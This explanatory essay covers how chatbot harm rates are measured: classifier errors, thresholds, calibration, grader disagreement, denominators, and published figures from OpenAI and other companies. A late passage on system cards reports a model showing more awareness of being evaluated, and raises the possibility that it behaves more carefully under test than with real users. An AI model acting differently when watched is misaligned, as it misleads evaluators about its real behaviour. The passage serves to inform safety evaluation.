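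If a classifier has very low recall, a near-zero harm rate is almost no evidence that harm is rare. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines a language model that looks for faults in the work of AI agents handling customers' transactions. The model caught about a fifth of the kinds of fault that were present. In one set of conversations it flagged nothing, and no formula can recover the true rate from a classifier that flags nothing. Even when such a classifier does flag something, the corrected rate is imprecise. A reported rate of 10% could mean a true rate anywhere from 29% to 56%, depending on the errors one assumes.

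Lee and colleagues add a confidence interval that includes uncertainty in recall and specificity as well as sampling error. In their simulations, intervals calculated from the raw rate almost never contained the true value, while the new ones contained it about 95% of the time. The correction requires people to label items to measure the classifier's errors, but those people could instead label a random sample and estimate the rate directly. Lee and colleagues compared the two approaches on the same labelling budget. None of the seven judges they tested was accurate enough for the correction to beat direct labelling on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes on chatbot answers, though one was on an easier benchmark.

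The correction works particularly badly for rare harms. By Lee and colleagues' formula, the corrected rate in the example has about four times the variance of a direct count from the same number of human labels. People who labelled 19,000 random conversations would find about 29 harmful ones and could estimate the rate as 0.15%, give or take 0.06 percentage points. Using those labels to correct the classifier's rate would widen the margin to about 0.11 points. The classifier's scores can still reduce the work by showing people which conversations to check, or by letting a company reuse one round of labelling for many later measurements.

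### Moving the threshold

Recall and specificity describe a classifier at one threshold. The next table shows results for the same million conversations at four thresholds the company might try. The row for 0.5 is the original example.

| Threshold | Recall | Specificity | Reported rate | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 2.14% | 7% |
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.995 | 0.63% | 21% |
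| 0.8 | 0.70 | 0.999 | 0.20% | 51% |
| 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.9999 | 0.07% | 86% |

The reported rate falls thirtyfold, although the chatbot and its users behave the same. The company could defend any of these settings, depending on whether it worries more about misses or false alarms.

A real example comes from *BEAVER* (2025), a method for calculating how likely a language model is to break a given rule. The researchers varied only the threshold of a toxicity classifier and counted how many of 318 prompts were "risky" for each of several models:

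| Model | Threshold 0.4 | Threshold 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 251 | 227 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 245 | 230 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 243 | 201 |

For Llama, the share of risky prompts fell from 76% to 63%. The model with the most risky prompts also changed, from Gemma at a threshold of 0.4 to Qwen at 0.8. These changes are much smaller than in the invented table, partly because many of these prompts were risky at any threshold.

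Researchers who use the same classifier set different thresholds. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025), a study of anti-Muslim content in India, counts a post as toxic when Google's Perspective service scores it above 0.2. The author chose 0.2 over 0.1 because it gave a better F1 score. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) cites earlier work that used a Perspective threshold of 0.6. Each threshold may suit the data it was used on, but the resulting rates aren't comparable.

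*"You" Is Not Toxic* also tries setting each classifier's threshold so that it flags the same share of comments as human labellers did. This makes the overall rate correct, because false alarms and misses are equally numerous, but the rate becomes wrong when the amount of harm changes. Suppose a classifier on the million-conversation service flags 1,500 conversations, 900 of them correctly, so that its rate matches the true 0.15%. If harm doubles to 0.30%, its measured rate will rise only to 0.24%.

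A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but may also miss many real violations, as it did with DeepSeek in the tests by Ovalle and colleagues. *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) tested a language model trained to write out its reasoning before deciding whether a text was safe. At the default threshold, the model caught 76.9% of unsafe texts, averaged over nine tests, but also flagged 15.3% of safe ones. When the threshold was tightened to allow false alarms on only 1% of safe texts, it caught 13.8% of unsafe ones. A version that answered without reasoning caught 40.0% at the same false alarm rate, although it was less accurate overall.

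The researchers found that the model grew more confident in its false alarms as it reasoned. In one case, its estimate of the chance that a harmless text was unsafe rose from an initial 9% to 99% by the end of its reasoning. Na (2026), in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, found even more extreme scores in a reasoning classifier for text and images, where 99.8% were practically 0 or 1.

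### What a score of 0.8 means

Adding up a classifier's scores is a way to estimate the number of harmful conversations without choosing a threshold. This works if the classifier is calibrated, meaning that about 80% of conversations with a score of 0.8 are harmful, about 10% of those with a score of 0.1 are, and so on. Ten conversations with a score of 0.8 would then give an estimate of eight harmful ones. Most classifiers don't come with a guarantee of calibration.

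To find out what the scores mean, a company can fit a calibration curve, which converts each score into an estimated probability of harm. It divides the items into bands by score, has people label a sample from each band, and calculates the share that they consider harmful. For the million conversations, this might give:

| Score | Conversations | Average score | Sum of scores | Harmful, according to labellers | Estimated harmful conversations |
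|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 to 1 | 700 | 0.97 | 679 | 86% | 600 |
| 0.8 to 0.95 | 1,350 | 0.87 | 1,175 | 33% | 450 |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | 4,290 | 0.63 | 2,703 | 7% | 300 |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | 15,070 | 0.38 | 5,727 | 0.6% | 90 |
| Below 0.3 | 978,590 | 0.02 | 19,572 | 0.006% | 60 |
| **Total** | **1,000,000** | | **29,856** | | **1,500** |

Summing the raw scores gives a harm rate of 3%, twenty times the true rate. About two thirds of that sum comes from the lowest band, where the score is only 0.02 but applies to nearly a million conversations. The calibrated scores sum to 1,500 harmful conversations, or 0.15%.

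The lowest band is the weak point of this method too. If people labelled 500 conversations from it, they would most likely find no harm and miss the band's 60 harmful conversations. If the 500 included one harmful conversation, they would estimate about 1,960 in the band, which would more than double the estimated total. A calibration curve lets the company concentrate its labelling on the higher scores, but it provides little information about harm that the classifier scores near zero.

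Grouping scores into bands is the simplest way to fit the curve. Isotonic regression also requires that the estimated probability never fall as the score rises. Platt scaling uses logistic regression to fit a smooth S-shaped curve. It needs less data but can be wrong if the true curve has another shape. Temperature scaling divides the model's raw outputs by a single number before turning them into probabilities. Dividing by more than 1 makes an overconfident model's probabilities less extreme. Temperature scaling leaves every verdict at the 0.5 threshold unchanged, so it can correct a sum of scores without changing the flagged share.

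Researchers usually summarize miscalibration with the expected calibration error. They group a model's verdicts by confidence, compare the average confidence in each group with the share of verdicts that are right, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. If a model assigns 95% confidence to each of 100 verdicts and 80 are right, the gap for that group is 15 percentage points.

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, measured the calibration error of nine guard models, which are safety classifiers built from language models, on 12 datasets. The lowest average error was 14.4% for users' requests and 11.4% for chatbot responses. Error varied widely between datasets. The first Llama Guard had an error of 9.0% on one set of requests and 68.1% on another. A model could also label accurately but be poorly calibrated.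 On requests written to evade safeguards, WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8% and a calibration error of 34.9%.

Calibration also depended on which chatbot wrote the responses. Llama Guard's calibration error ranged from 10.5% on responses from Llama 2 to 49.4% on responses from Solar. A company that calibrated this classifier on its own chatbot could not safely assume that the calibration would hold for a competitor's. The study also tested temperature scaling, using one dataset to set the temperature for all the others because companies often have no labels for the data they want to measure. This usually reduced the error a little, but it raised the average error of the best classifier for responses from 11.4% to 14.5%.

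In another experiment, they replaced chatbots' responses with a single blank space and used three versions of Llama Guard to assess whether the response was safe. Llama Guard 3 gave the blank an average 62.9% chance of being safe when the user's request was harmless, but only 16.4% when the request was harmful. With a classifier like this, a company's rate of harmful responses could rise because users asked for worse things, even if the chatbot refused them all.

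Newer classifiers have better calibrated scores. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports an average calibration error of 8.75% for its own model, the lowest in its comparison, and finds that Qwen3Guard and WildGuard label texts well but their confidence scores are less reliable. Na's classifier, which gives a score without written reasoning, had a calibration error of 4.3%, which temperature scaling cut to 1.5%. That is good enough for deciding which cases to send to a human reviewer, but may not be for estimating a harm rate of 0.15% by adding up scores. If errors averaging 1.5 percentage points were all overestimates, the total could be ten times too high.

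Good results on one kind of data also may not carry over to another. *UniGuard* (2026) found that an uncalibrated classifier's confidence scores shifted when it moved to a different kind of task, such as judging an AI agent's actions, so a threshold chosen for the first task no longer meant the same thing on the second. *CorrectGuard* (2026) trained separate models to estimate how likely a classifier's verdict was to be right. On unfamiliar datasets, even the best combination was off by about 20 percentage points on average. The estimates still ranked verdicts well by reliability, so they could help reviewers decide what to check first, but adding them up would not give a trustworthy rate.

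### Reusing a calibration on new data

A company that reports every quarter would like to label conversations once and reuse the results. Wu and Resnick (2024), in *Calibrate-Extrapolate*, describe what it must assume to do this. The company first calibrates the classifier on a base dataset, such as the first quarter's conversations, to learn how scores relate to true labels. It then runs the classifier on new, unlabelled conversations and assumes that something it learned from the base dataset still holds.

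It can assume either of two things:

- **A stable calibration curve.** An item with a given score is as likely to be harmful as before. The company converts each new score with the old curve and adds up the results.
- **Stable class-conditional densities.** Harmful items receive the same spread of scores as before, and so do harmless items, but the proportions of the two may change. The company looks for the mixture of harmful and harmless items that best reproduces the new scores.

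The Rogan-Gladen correction belongs with the second assumption, because it treats recall and specificity as fixed.

The choice matters most when something has changed. Suppose a fraud campaign raises the share of harmful conversations on the service from 0.15% to 1.5%, with the same kinds of harm as before. Recall and specificity stay the same, and the classifier now flags 1.84% of conversations. The Rogan-Gladen correction correctly gives 1.5%. A company that used the simplest form of the old calibration curve, with one probability for flagged conversations and another for the rest, would still assume that only 21% of flags were right and would estimate about 0.4%.

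Now suppose harm stays at 0.15% but crime novelists join the service, raising false alarms from 0.5% to 0.6% of harmless conversations. The correction treats all the extra flags as real harm and gives an estimate of 0.26%, while the old calibration curve gives 0.17%. Wu and Resnick explain that assuming a fixed calibration curve dampens changes in the scores, and assuming fixed class-conditional densities amplifies them.

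They suggest thinking about causes to choose between the two assumptions. A disease causes symptoms, so sick people should produce similar test results however many of them there are, which supports the second assumption. On social media, the words of a comment cause readers to find it toxic, which favours the first. But they point out that this reasoning doesn't guarantee a stable curve. Two kinds of comment can get the same score but differ in how often people find them toxic, so a change in their mix would change the curve.

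To measure how much error a wrong assumption causes, they simulated a strong and a weak classifier on datasets of 20,000 items. The class-conditional densities stayed the same between datasets in the first two rows below, and the calibration curve stayed the same in the last two.

| What stayed the same | Classifier | True rate in new data | Estimate assuming stable densities | Estimate assuming a stable curve |
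|---|---|---|---|---|
| Densities | Strong | 60.0% | 60.2% | 52.6% |
| Densities | Weak | 60.0% | 60.5% | 23.9% |
| Curve | Strong | 59.7% | 63.1% | 58.2% |
| Curve | Weak | 33.4% | 98.0% | 33.3% |

Even the weak classifier gave a good estimate when the assumption was right. When it was wrong, the strong classifier's estimate was off by less than eight points, while the weak one's was off by 36 in one case and almost 65 in the other. A better classifier therefore gives some protection against a wrong assumption, which the company may be unable to detect. The simulated rates are far higher than those of most harms, so the simulations are more useful for showing how the error arises than for estimating its size in a harm report.

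Calibration also mattered. In one of the base datasets, where the true rate was 20%, adding up the scores gave an estimate of 39.7% before calibration and 20.4% after.

Wu and Resnick estimated how many comments on news stories were toxic on Reddit, Twitter/X and YouTube in each week of 2022. They used Perspective and calibrated it on about 1,150 comments per platform from August 2021, each labelled by five crowdworkers. The raw scores greatly overstated toxicity on all three platforms, and the same score corresponded to a different probability of toxicity on each. For example, a YouTube comment that scored 0.5 was more likely to be toxic than a Reddit comment with that score.

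Towards the end of 2022, Twitter/X was more toxic than Reddit if the calibration curve had stayed the same, and less toxic if the densities had. The sampling error was small compared with the effect of this choice of assumption. The team thought the stable curve more plausible, partly because its estimates jumped less when Perspective changed during the year. A company that published only the sampling error would have made its ranking look far more certain than it was.

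They recommend trying both assumptions with two independent classifiers. If the classifiers produce similar rates under one assumption, that assumption is probably the better one. This is a sensible check, but two classifiers trained on similar data may make the same errors and produce similar rates that are both wrong. The only direct test is to label some of the new data.

Later work on language-model judges is similarly divided. Lee and colleagues favour the Rogan-Gladen correction because it stays unbiased when prevalence differs between the labelled sample and the data being measured, as long as the judge's error rates on correct and incorrect answers are the same in both. This is useful when a company deliberately adds extra harmful examples to its labelled sample. The main alternative, prediction-powered inference, starts with the rate that people found in a labelled sample, then adds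 the classifier's rate on all the data minus its rate on the sample. A refinement called PPI++ gives the classifier less weight when it is inaccurate. In the comparison in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), PPI++ gave more precise estimates than the Rogan-Gladen correction. However, PPI++ needs a labelled sample from the system being measured, so each new chatbot usually needs new labels.

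Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested what happens when someone measures a judge's errors once and uses them for two models. Mistral Large graded answers to biology questions from Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5. Fiedler measured the judge's quality as recall + specificity − 1, which is the denominator of the correction. A score of 0 means the judge does no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect. The judge scored 0.38 on Qwen's answers and 0.09 on Gemma's.

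Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen, but the judge's raw grades put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting the grades with shared error rates put it 33 points behind, with a confidence interval that excluded the true difference. With separate error rates for each model, the interval was too wide to be useful. The PPI++ estimate had Gemma ahead by 14.9 points, about three times the true lead.

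Biology was the harder of the two subjects Fiedler examined in detail, and the judge performed unusually badly on it. But a vendor could take the same shortcut with harm rates by measuring its classifier's recall and specificity once and publishing them for several chatbot companies to use in correcting their rates. Liu and colleagues' results for different chatbots suggest that this would often be unreliable. Fiedler recommends that evaluators publish recall and specificity for each model, with confidence intervals, and make weaker claims when those figures are poor, instead of choosing whichever method gives the result they like best.

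### Measured errors in safety graders

Bin Safi (2026), in *The Missing Compliance Class*, shows how far a harm rate can depend on the grader. She collected 900 responses from one model to harmful requests and 900 from another, and gave eight graders the same instructions. The graders sorted the responses into refusals, evasive answers, harmful compliance and gibberish. These are the shares that six of them labelled as harmful compliance:

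| Grader | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 1.7% | 0.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 7.1% | 5.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.9% | 14.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 22.0% | 19.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 24.8% | 18.2% |

On the first set, the highest rate was almost 25 times the lowest. On the second, Llama-3.1-8B labelled no responses as harmful compliance. Of the 128 that Gemini 2.5 Flash, which Bin Safi used as a reference, had labelled harmful, Llama labelled 96 evasive and 32 refusals. The two models' labels still matched on 78.0% of the responses. Gemini had labelled 71.6% of the responses refusals, so a program that answered "refusal" every time would have matched it nearly as often.

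Without the three smallest graders, the highest rate was about two to three times the lowest. Size alone didn't explain the failures, since gpt-oss-20b reported slightly more harmful compliance than the much larger gpt-oss-120b. Human annotators labelled a sample from each set and estimated harm rates of 27.1% and 28.2%, against 16.5% and 14.9% for Gemini on the same responses. The samples were small, but they suggest that Gemini, the reference grader, also missed a good deal of harm.

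Bin Safi proposes publishing how many responses the grader put in each category, which takes no extra work. If the grader labeled no answers harmful and hundreds evasive, readers should look at some of the evasive ones. The counts can show that a grader hardly ever uses a category, but not whether a more ordinary-looking count is correct.

Other graders err in the opposite direction. In *MUSE*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) compared GPT-5.2's labels with their own on 140 responses from AI models. When GPT-5.2 labelled a response as fully complying with a harmful request, the researchers agreed only 58% of the time. GPT-5.2 caught 94% of the responses that they labelled full compliance, but the sample contained relatively few responses that it had labelled refusals, so this figure may well be lower across all the responses.

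When the results were adjusted to reflect how common each label was, GPT-5.2 was 98% accurate at separating full compliance from everything else. A company could advertise that accuracy while 42% of the responses it reported as harmful were false positives. Most of the uncertainty was over whether a response complied fully or only partly, which people also found difficult. On 50 responses that were each labelled by two people, agreement beyond chance was 0.56.

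GPT-5.2 was nevertheless the stricter of the two judges that the team considered. On the same 190 responses, it labelled 4.7% as full compliance, while GPT-4o labelled 12.1%. A regulator can't apply one standard adjustment to rates like these. The rate from Llama-3.1-8B should be raised by a large amount and the one from GPT-5.2 should probably be lowered, and the size of either adjustment depends on errors that someone has to measure on the responses the company is reporting.

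## Which conversations are counted

Even with a perfect classifier, a company's harm rate depends on which responses someone chooses to count and what they divide the count by. For example, a chatbot might have a million users, who hold 4 million conversations in a week and receive 40 million responses. They make 20,000 risky requests, such as asking how to hurt someone, and the model writes harmful responses to 2,000 of them. These harmful responses occur in 1,000 conversations with 800 users. A filter blocks 1,500 of the harmful responses, so users see 500, of which 50 are severe.

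| What the company counts | What it divides by | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses, before the filter | Risky requests | 10% |
| Users with a harmful response, before the filter | Users | 0.08% |
| Conversations with a harmful response, before the filter | Conversations | 0.025% |
| Harmful responses, before the filter | Responses | 0.005% |
| Harmful responses, after the filter | Responses | 0.00125% |
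| Severe responses, after the filter | Responses | 0.000125% |

All six rates are correct, and the highest is 80,000 times the lowest. Changes in the service also affect them differently. If the company launches a coding tool that doubles the number of responses without adding harm, the last three rates halve. The first stays at 10%, because the model handles risky requests the same way as before.

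A rate per conversation also depends on how long conversations are. If every response has a one in 1,000 chance of being harmful, a conversation with ten responses has a 1% chance of containing at least one harmful response, and a conversation with a hundred has a 9.5% chance. The gap would be smaller if harmful responses came in clusters, but a company's rate per conversation will usually rise if its users start having longer conversations.

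Social media platforms often choose between counting posts and counting views. Suppose 1,000 of a million posts are harmful, and the average post gets 100 views. The harm rate per post is 0.1%. If the platform ranks the harmful posts so low that each gets ten views, they account for about 0.01% of views. If one of them then spreads to two million people, the harmful share of views rises to about 2%, while the harmful share of posts stays at 0.1%.

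### ChatGPT users in distress

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how often people show signs of a mental health crisis when they use ChatGPT. It gives each estimate both by user and by message:

| Possible signs of | Users active in a given week | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal thoughts, plans or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
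| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

These rates measure distress among users, so they include a person who writes about suicide and gets an excellent answer. On a service with 100 million weekly users, 0.15% would be 150,000 people a week.

The share of users is higher than the share of messages because one worrying message is enough to count a user for the whole week, while that user's other messages lower the share of messages. Dividing the share of messages by the share of users gives the number of flagged messages per flagged user, as a fraction of the number of messages an average user sends. For psychosis and mania this is 0.01 ÷ 0.07, or one seventh. If the average user sent 35 messages a week, a flagged user would have sent about five flagged ones. Because 0.01% could be rounded from anything between 0.005% and 0.015%, that number could be anywhere from two to eight.

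The same calculation doesn't work for suicide, because the two figures have different definitions. OpenAI counts a user only if a conversation contains explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, but it counts any message that contains explicit or implicit signs of suicidal ideation or intent. Someone who wrote "I hope I don't wake up tomorrow" might therefore add to the share of messages but not the share of users. If OpenAI had used the broader definition for both, the share of users would presumably be higher than 0.15%.

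The length of the period matters too. Suppose everyone on a service logs in every week, and 0.15% of users are in crisis in any given week. Over four weeks, the share will be about 0.6% if different people are in crisis each week, but still 0.15% if the same people are in crisis throughout. The weekly figure doesn't distinguish these cases, although four times as many people need help in the first.

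OpenAI warns that these conversations are so rare that small changes in how it measures them can greatly change its estimates. It also says it has to accept some false positives to find a useful share of the real cases. Because the harms are so rare, false positives could make up a large part of the 0.15%, but OpenAI reports neither the precision nor the recall of its detection. Readers also can't add the three categories together, because some users show signs of more than one.

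### Three measurements of one improvement

OpenAI also measured how well ChatGPT responded to these users. In October 2025 it updated GPT-5, ChatGPT's default model, and estimated how much less often the new version gave responses that fell short of its standards. It used live traffic, automated tests on more than 1,000 difficult conversations on each subject, and psychiatrists' and psychologists' reviews of over 1,800 responses. The table gives the reduction found by each method. For the automated tests, it is calculated from the share of responses that met OpenAI's standards before and after the update.

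| Subject | Live traffic | Automated test | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis and mania | 65% | 89% (compliance rose from 27% to 92%) | 39% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 65% | 61% (from 77% to 91%) | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | 80% | 94% (from 50% to 97%) | 42% |

Every method found an improvement on every subject, which is good evidence that the new model responds better by OpenAI's standards. The size of the improvement is much harder to determine because the clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o, an older model, while the other two methods compared it with the 15 August version of GPT-5. The differences between the columns are therefore only suggestive.

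But the different starting points probably don't explain the whole gap. In the automated test on psychosis and mania, 73% of responses from GPT-5, the August model, were undesired, against 8% of the new model's. The clinicians found 39% fewer undesired responses from the new model than from GPT-4o. If they had applied the same standard to the same kind of conversation, GPT-4o's share would have been about 13%, and GPT-5 would have been more than five times as bad as the model it replaced. That's possible, but it seems more likely that the clinicians also saw different conversations or applied a different standard.

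Disagreement among the clinicians could also have made the reductions they measured smaller. They agreed on whether a response was desirable between 71% and 77% of the time, but two clinicians who each marked 30% of responses as undesirable at random would agree 58% of the time. If each clinician gave the wrong label at random in about 15% of cases, they would agree 74% of the time. If the true share of undesired responses then fell by 80%, from 40% to 8%, the measured fall would be only about half, from 43% to 21%. Averaging several clinicians' labels for each response would reduce this effect.

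The automated tests may err in the other direction because of how OpenAI chose the conversations. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says that the tests were built around cases that its existing models did not yet handle well. Suppose two models each mishandle 10% of conversations at random. On 1,000 conversations that the old model mishandled, the old model will score 0% and the new one about 90%, though they are equally safe. OpenAI's selection was less extreme, since the August model handled 27% of the conversations about psychosis and mania properly. But the tests for mental health and emotional reliance were new, and by the addendum's exact scores, the share of conversations mishandled fell by 90% and 95% on them. The largest fall in the other 11 categories was 58%, and the score for extremism got slightly worse. Some of the difference is surely real, because the update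 was meant to improve responses on mental health and emotional reliance.

OpenAI also published self-harm results for two other sets of conversations, one about users' intent to harm themselves and one about requests for instructions. The rate of bad responses fell by 47% and 44% on these sets, compared with 61% in the table above. The August model scored 87% and 81% on them, so no mixture of the two sets could produce the 77% it scored in the other test. That test must have used different conversations or a stricter definition of a good response.

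The live figures aren't fully comparable with each other either. The 65% for psychosis and mania covers only challenging conversations about mental health. The 65% for self-harm covers a period when OpenAI introduced other safeguards as well as the new model. OpenAI had also begun to send sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones. These measures benefit users just as a better model would, but the self-harm figure can't be credited to the model alone.

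OpenAI reports how far the live rates fell, but not the rates. A fall of 65% could be from 20% to 7% or from 1% to 0.35%. If users show signs of suicidal thoughts in 0.05% of messages, and ChatGPT mishandles 7% of those, then about 35 messages in a million get a bad answer. If it mishandles 0.35%, fewer than two in a million do. A regulator would probably respond very differently to these two rates.

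The grid, with three subjects measured by three methods, resembles the one Campbell and Fiske used to test construct validity. If the methods measured the same quality, they should roughly agree on where ChatGPT improved most. The automated tests found the largest improvement for emotional reliance and the smallest for self-harm. The clinicians found the largest for self-harm and the smallest for psychosis and mania. With only three subjects and two different starting points, this disagreement could easily be a coincidence. OpenAI could have made the comparison far more informative by asking the clinicians to rate the August model's responses to the same conversations. Even then, all three methods would measure only the quality of what ChatGPT wrote, not whether users were better off.

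### What the 2026 system cards test

AI companies now publish a system card, a report on a model's abilities and safety, with most major releases. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra gives scores for the model without the live product's safeguards, on prompts that are harder than ordinary traffic. Testing without safeguards is useful because it shows what would happen if a filter failed. But users normally encounter the model with its safeguards, so their exposure to harm could be much lower than the test suggests.

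Tables in the same system card can measure different things. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra's responses to users under 18 with its protections for teenagers switched on, but ran the main test without system-level safeguards. A reader comparing the two tables might conclude that the model treats teenagers more safely than adults, but the added protections could explain part of the difference. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (October 2026), which covers GPT-6.1 Terra, has separate sections on difficult prompts, users under 18, simulated users who try to provoke bad answers about mental health, and cases that real users flagged. A failure rate from one section applies only to the group of conversations tested there.

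An outside test shows how much the extra safeguards can change a result. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes testing one model with different safeguards, using requests about evading biosecurity screening. An early version without the separate biological classifiers rarely refused, while versions with all the live product's safeguards refused every time. A company could truthfully have reported a refusal rate near zero or one of 100%, so a reader would need to know which version it had tested. SecureBio told OpenAI about the weakness, which testing only the full product would have missed, and OpenAI then supplied a version that refused every request even without the separate classifiers.

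Safeguards can also be as simple as written instructions. In its system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports that the model handled harmful requests better on claude.ai, where the system prompt contains safety instructions, than through the developer interface with no system prompt. A harm rate measured on claude.ai would therefore be a poor guide to the rate in an app that uses the same model without safety instructions. Products that share a model can also differ in their filters. According to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Anthropic adds classifiers to Fable.

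When a safeguard passes a request to another model, evaluators must decide whose answer to count. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes how two testing companies scored Claude Fable 5, which handed some requests to Claude Opus 4.8. Artificial Analysis included the answers from Opus in Fable's score. Vals AI published two scores, one that included them and one that treated every refusal as a failure. These were tests of ability, but harm rates also depend on which requests are counted. If a filter blocks 900 of 1,000 risky requests and the model answers the other 100, ten of them harmfully, the harm rate is 1% of requests or 10% of answers.

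A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews OpenAI's November system card, in which OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing it was being evaluated than GPT-6 Astra had. If a model is more careful when it suspects a test, it can fail less often on test prompts than on identical messages from real users. Testing it on a representative sample of conversations wouldn't solve this if the model could still recognise the test from something else.

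### Harm that builds up over a conversation

Most of these rates depend on the assumption that each response can be judged separately. That assumption often fails for self-harm and violence, where something the user said earlier can make an ordinary question alarming. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes how the company gave ChatGPT "safety summaries", short notes on worrying remarks from a user's earlier conversations. A classifier that judges only the last exchange lacks that context.

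OpenAI tested these changes on cases designed to be difficult. In long single conversations, safe responses increased by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. In tests of GPT-5.5 Instant across several conversations, they increased by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. So which category improved more depends on whether the test covers one conversation or several.

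These percentages describe growth in safe responses, which is easy to mistake for a fall in unsafe ones. A 50% increase could mean that safe responses rose from 60% to 90%, which would cut unsafe responses by three quarters, from 40% to 10%. It could also mean that safe responses rose from 20% to 30%, which would cut unsafe responses only from 80% to 70%. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates, so readers can't tell which is closer to what happened.

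### Whether severe harm counts for more

A simple harm rate ignores severity, so it can fall while serious harm grows. Suppose a chatbot produces 90 mildly harmful responses and 10 severe ones in one month, and 40 mild and 20 severe ones in the next. The total falls from 100 to 60, and the company can report a 40% improvement. But if a severe response counts as much as ten mild ones, the weighted total rises from 190 to 240.

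In this example, harm increases whenever a severe response counts for more than five mild ones. The right weight depends on how much worse people think one harm is than another, so no experiment can establish it. A company that publishes only a weighted total has made that judgement for its readers. If it also publishes the count at each severity level, a regulator can apply its own weights.

A company can also count only severe cases. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI ran a simulation using more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, its coding agent, and found roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. A severity cutoff keeps trivial cases from dominating the result, but the size of the improvement depends on where the company sets the cutoff. The simulation also used tasks from OpenAI's own staff, who may use a coding agent quite differently from its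 customers.

### Numbers with no denominator

Some published figures are counts without a denominator. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter, after finding signs of possible violence on ChatGPT. Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company gave no number of users or conversations, no figure for an earlier quarter, and no breakdown by country or type of threat. A rise to 400 next year might result from more violent users, more users in total, a better classifier or a greater willingness to call the police.

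OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months, starting in early 2027, but according to Rijo, it hasn't committed to particular metrics. A regulator who wants to know whether OpenAI refers too many people to the police or too few would need to compare referrals with the number of credible threats, including those OpenAI missed or decided not to report, not just with the number of conversations.

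Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, considers the lack of denominators the most important unsolved measurement problem in the field. He uses healthcare to show that choosing one can be difficult even when the data exist. A hospital calculating the rate of patient harm could count all the outputs its AI systems produce, the clinical decisions in which a doctor responded to an AI recommendation, or the patient visits in which any AI system was active. If ten patients are harmed during 1,000 such visits, which involve 5,000 AI-assisted decisions and 200,000 outputs, the rate is 1% of visits, 0.2% of decisions or 0.005% of outputs.

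Counting decisions would probably give Santoro the most useful figure, because they are the point at which AI affects care. Most electronic health records don't mark these decisions, although he thinks better logging could fix that. He adds that even a well-measured rate wouldn't show whether AI caused the harm, which would require a comparison with patients treated without AI. He also wants rates broken down by race, gender, insurance status and type of care. If each patient is involved in about the same number of decisions, an overall rate of 0.2% could combine 0.1% for nine-tenths of patients with 1.1% for the other tenth.

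### Compliance data used as a ranking

Santoro thinks self-driving cars largely avoid this problem, because regulators can divide crashes by miles driven and compare companies. In *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) use the same industry to argue that such comparisons can mislead. They worry that people use data companies collected for monitoring or compliance to decide whose system is safer.

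California's disengagement reports are their clearest example. Companies that tested self-driving cars on the state's public roads had to report how many miles they drove and how often a car left self-driving mode, for instance because the human driver had to take over. The resulting rate per mile depends partly on where a company tests. One company might test on quiet suburban roads and another in a crowded city centre. If the first has 10 disengagements in 100,000 miles and the second has 30 over the same distance, the second may still have the better system. The state's vehicle department describes the reports as records of each company's activity, not as a comparison between companies.

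Lin and colleagues identify four ways in which data can fail to match the claim that people base on them. All four apply to chatbots:

| Mismatch | In driving | In a chatbot's harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Construct: the event is not the quality of interest | A driver may take over out of caution when there was no danger. | A classifier may flag a response that hurt nobody. |
| Exposure: the opportunities for harm are unknown or differ | A company whose cars drive more miles will usually have more crashes. | A company with more users will usually make more police referrals. |
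| Domain: the conditions differ | One company drives in the suburbs and another in a city centre. | One chatbot helps with homework and another acts as a companion. |
| Capture and governance: companies record events differently and control the evidence | Some companies learn more about their cars' crashes than others do. | One company scans every conversation and another scans a small sample for certain topics. |

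US federal crash reports have several of these problems. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration requires companies to report certain crashes, but the reports may be incomplete or unverified, several can describe the same crash, and they don't include the miles driven. Researchers made a better comparison by studying 7.14 million miles driven by Waymo's cars without a human driver and comparing the crashes with benchmarks for human drivers. They could calculate crashes per mile only because Waymo had the mileage data and took part in the research. Lin and colleagues point out that the organisation with the best evidence is often the least independent. They don't think Waymo's involvement is a reason to reject the study, but they want outsiders to be able to see the definitions and repeat the analysis where possible.

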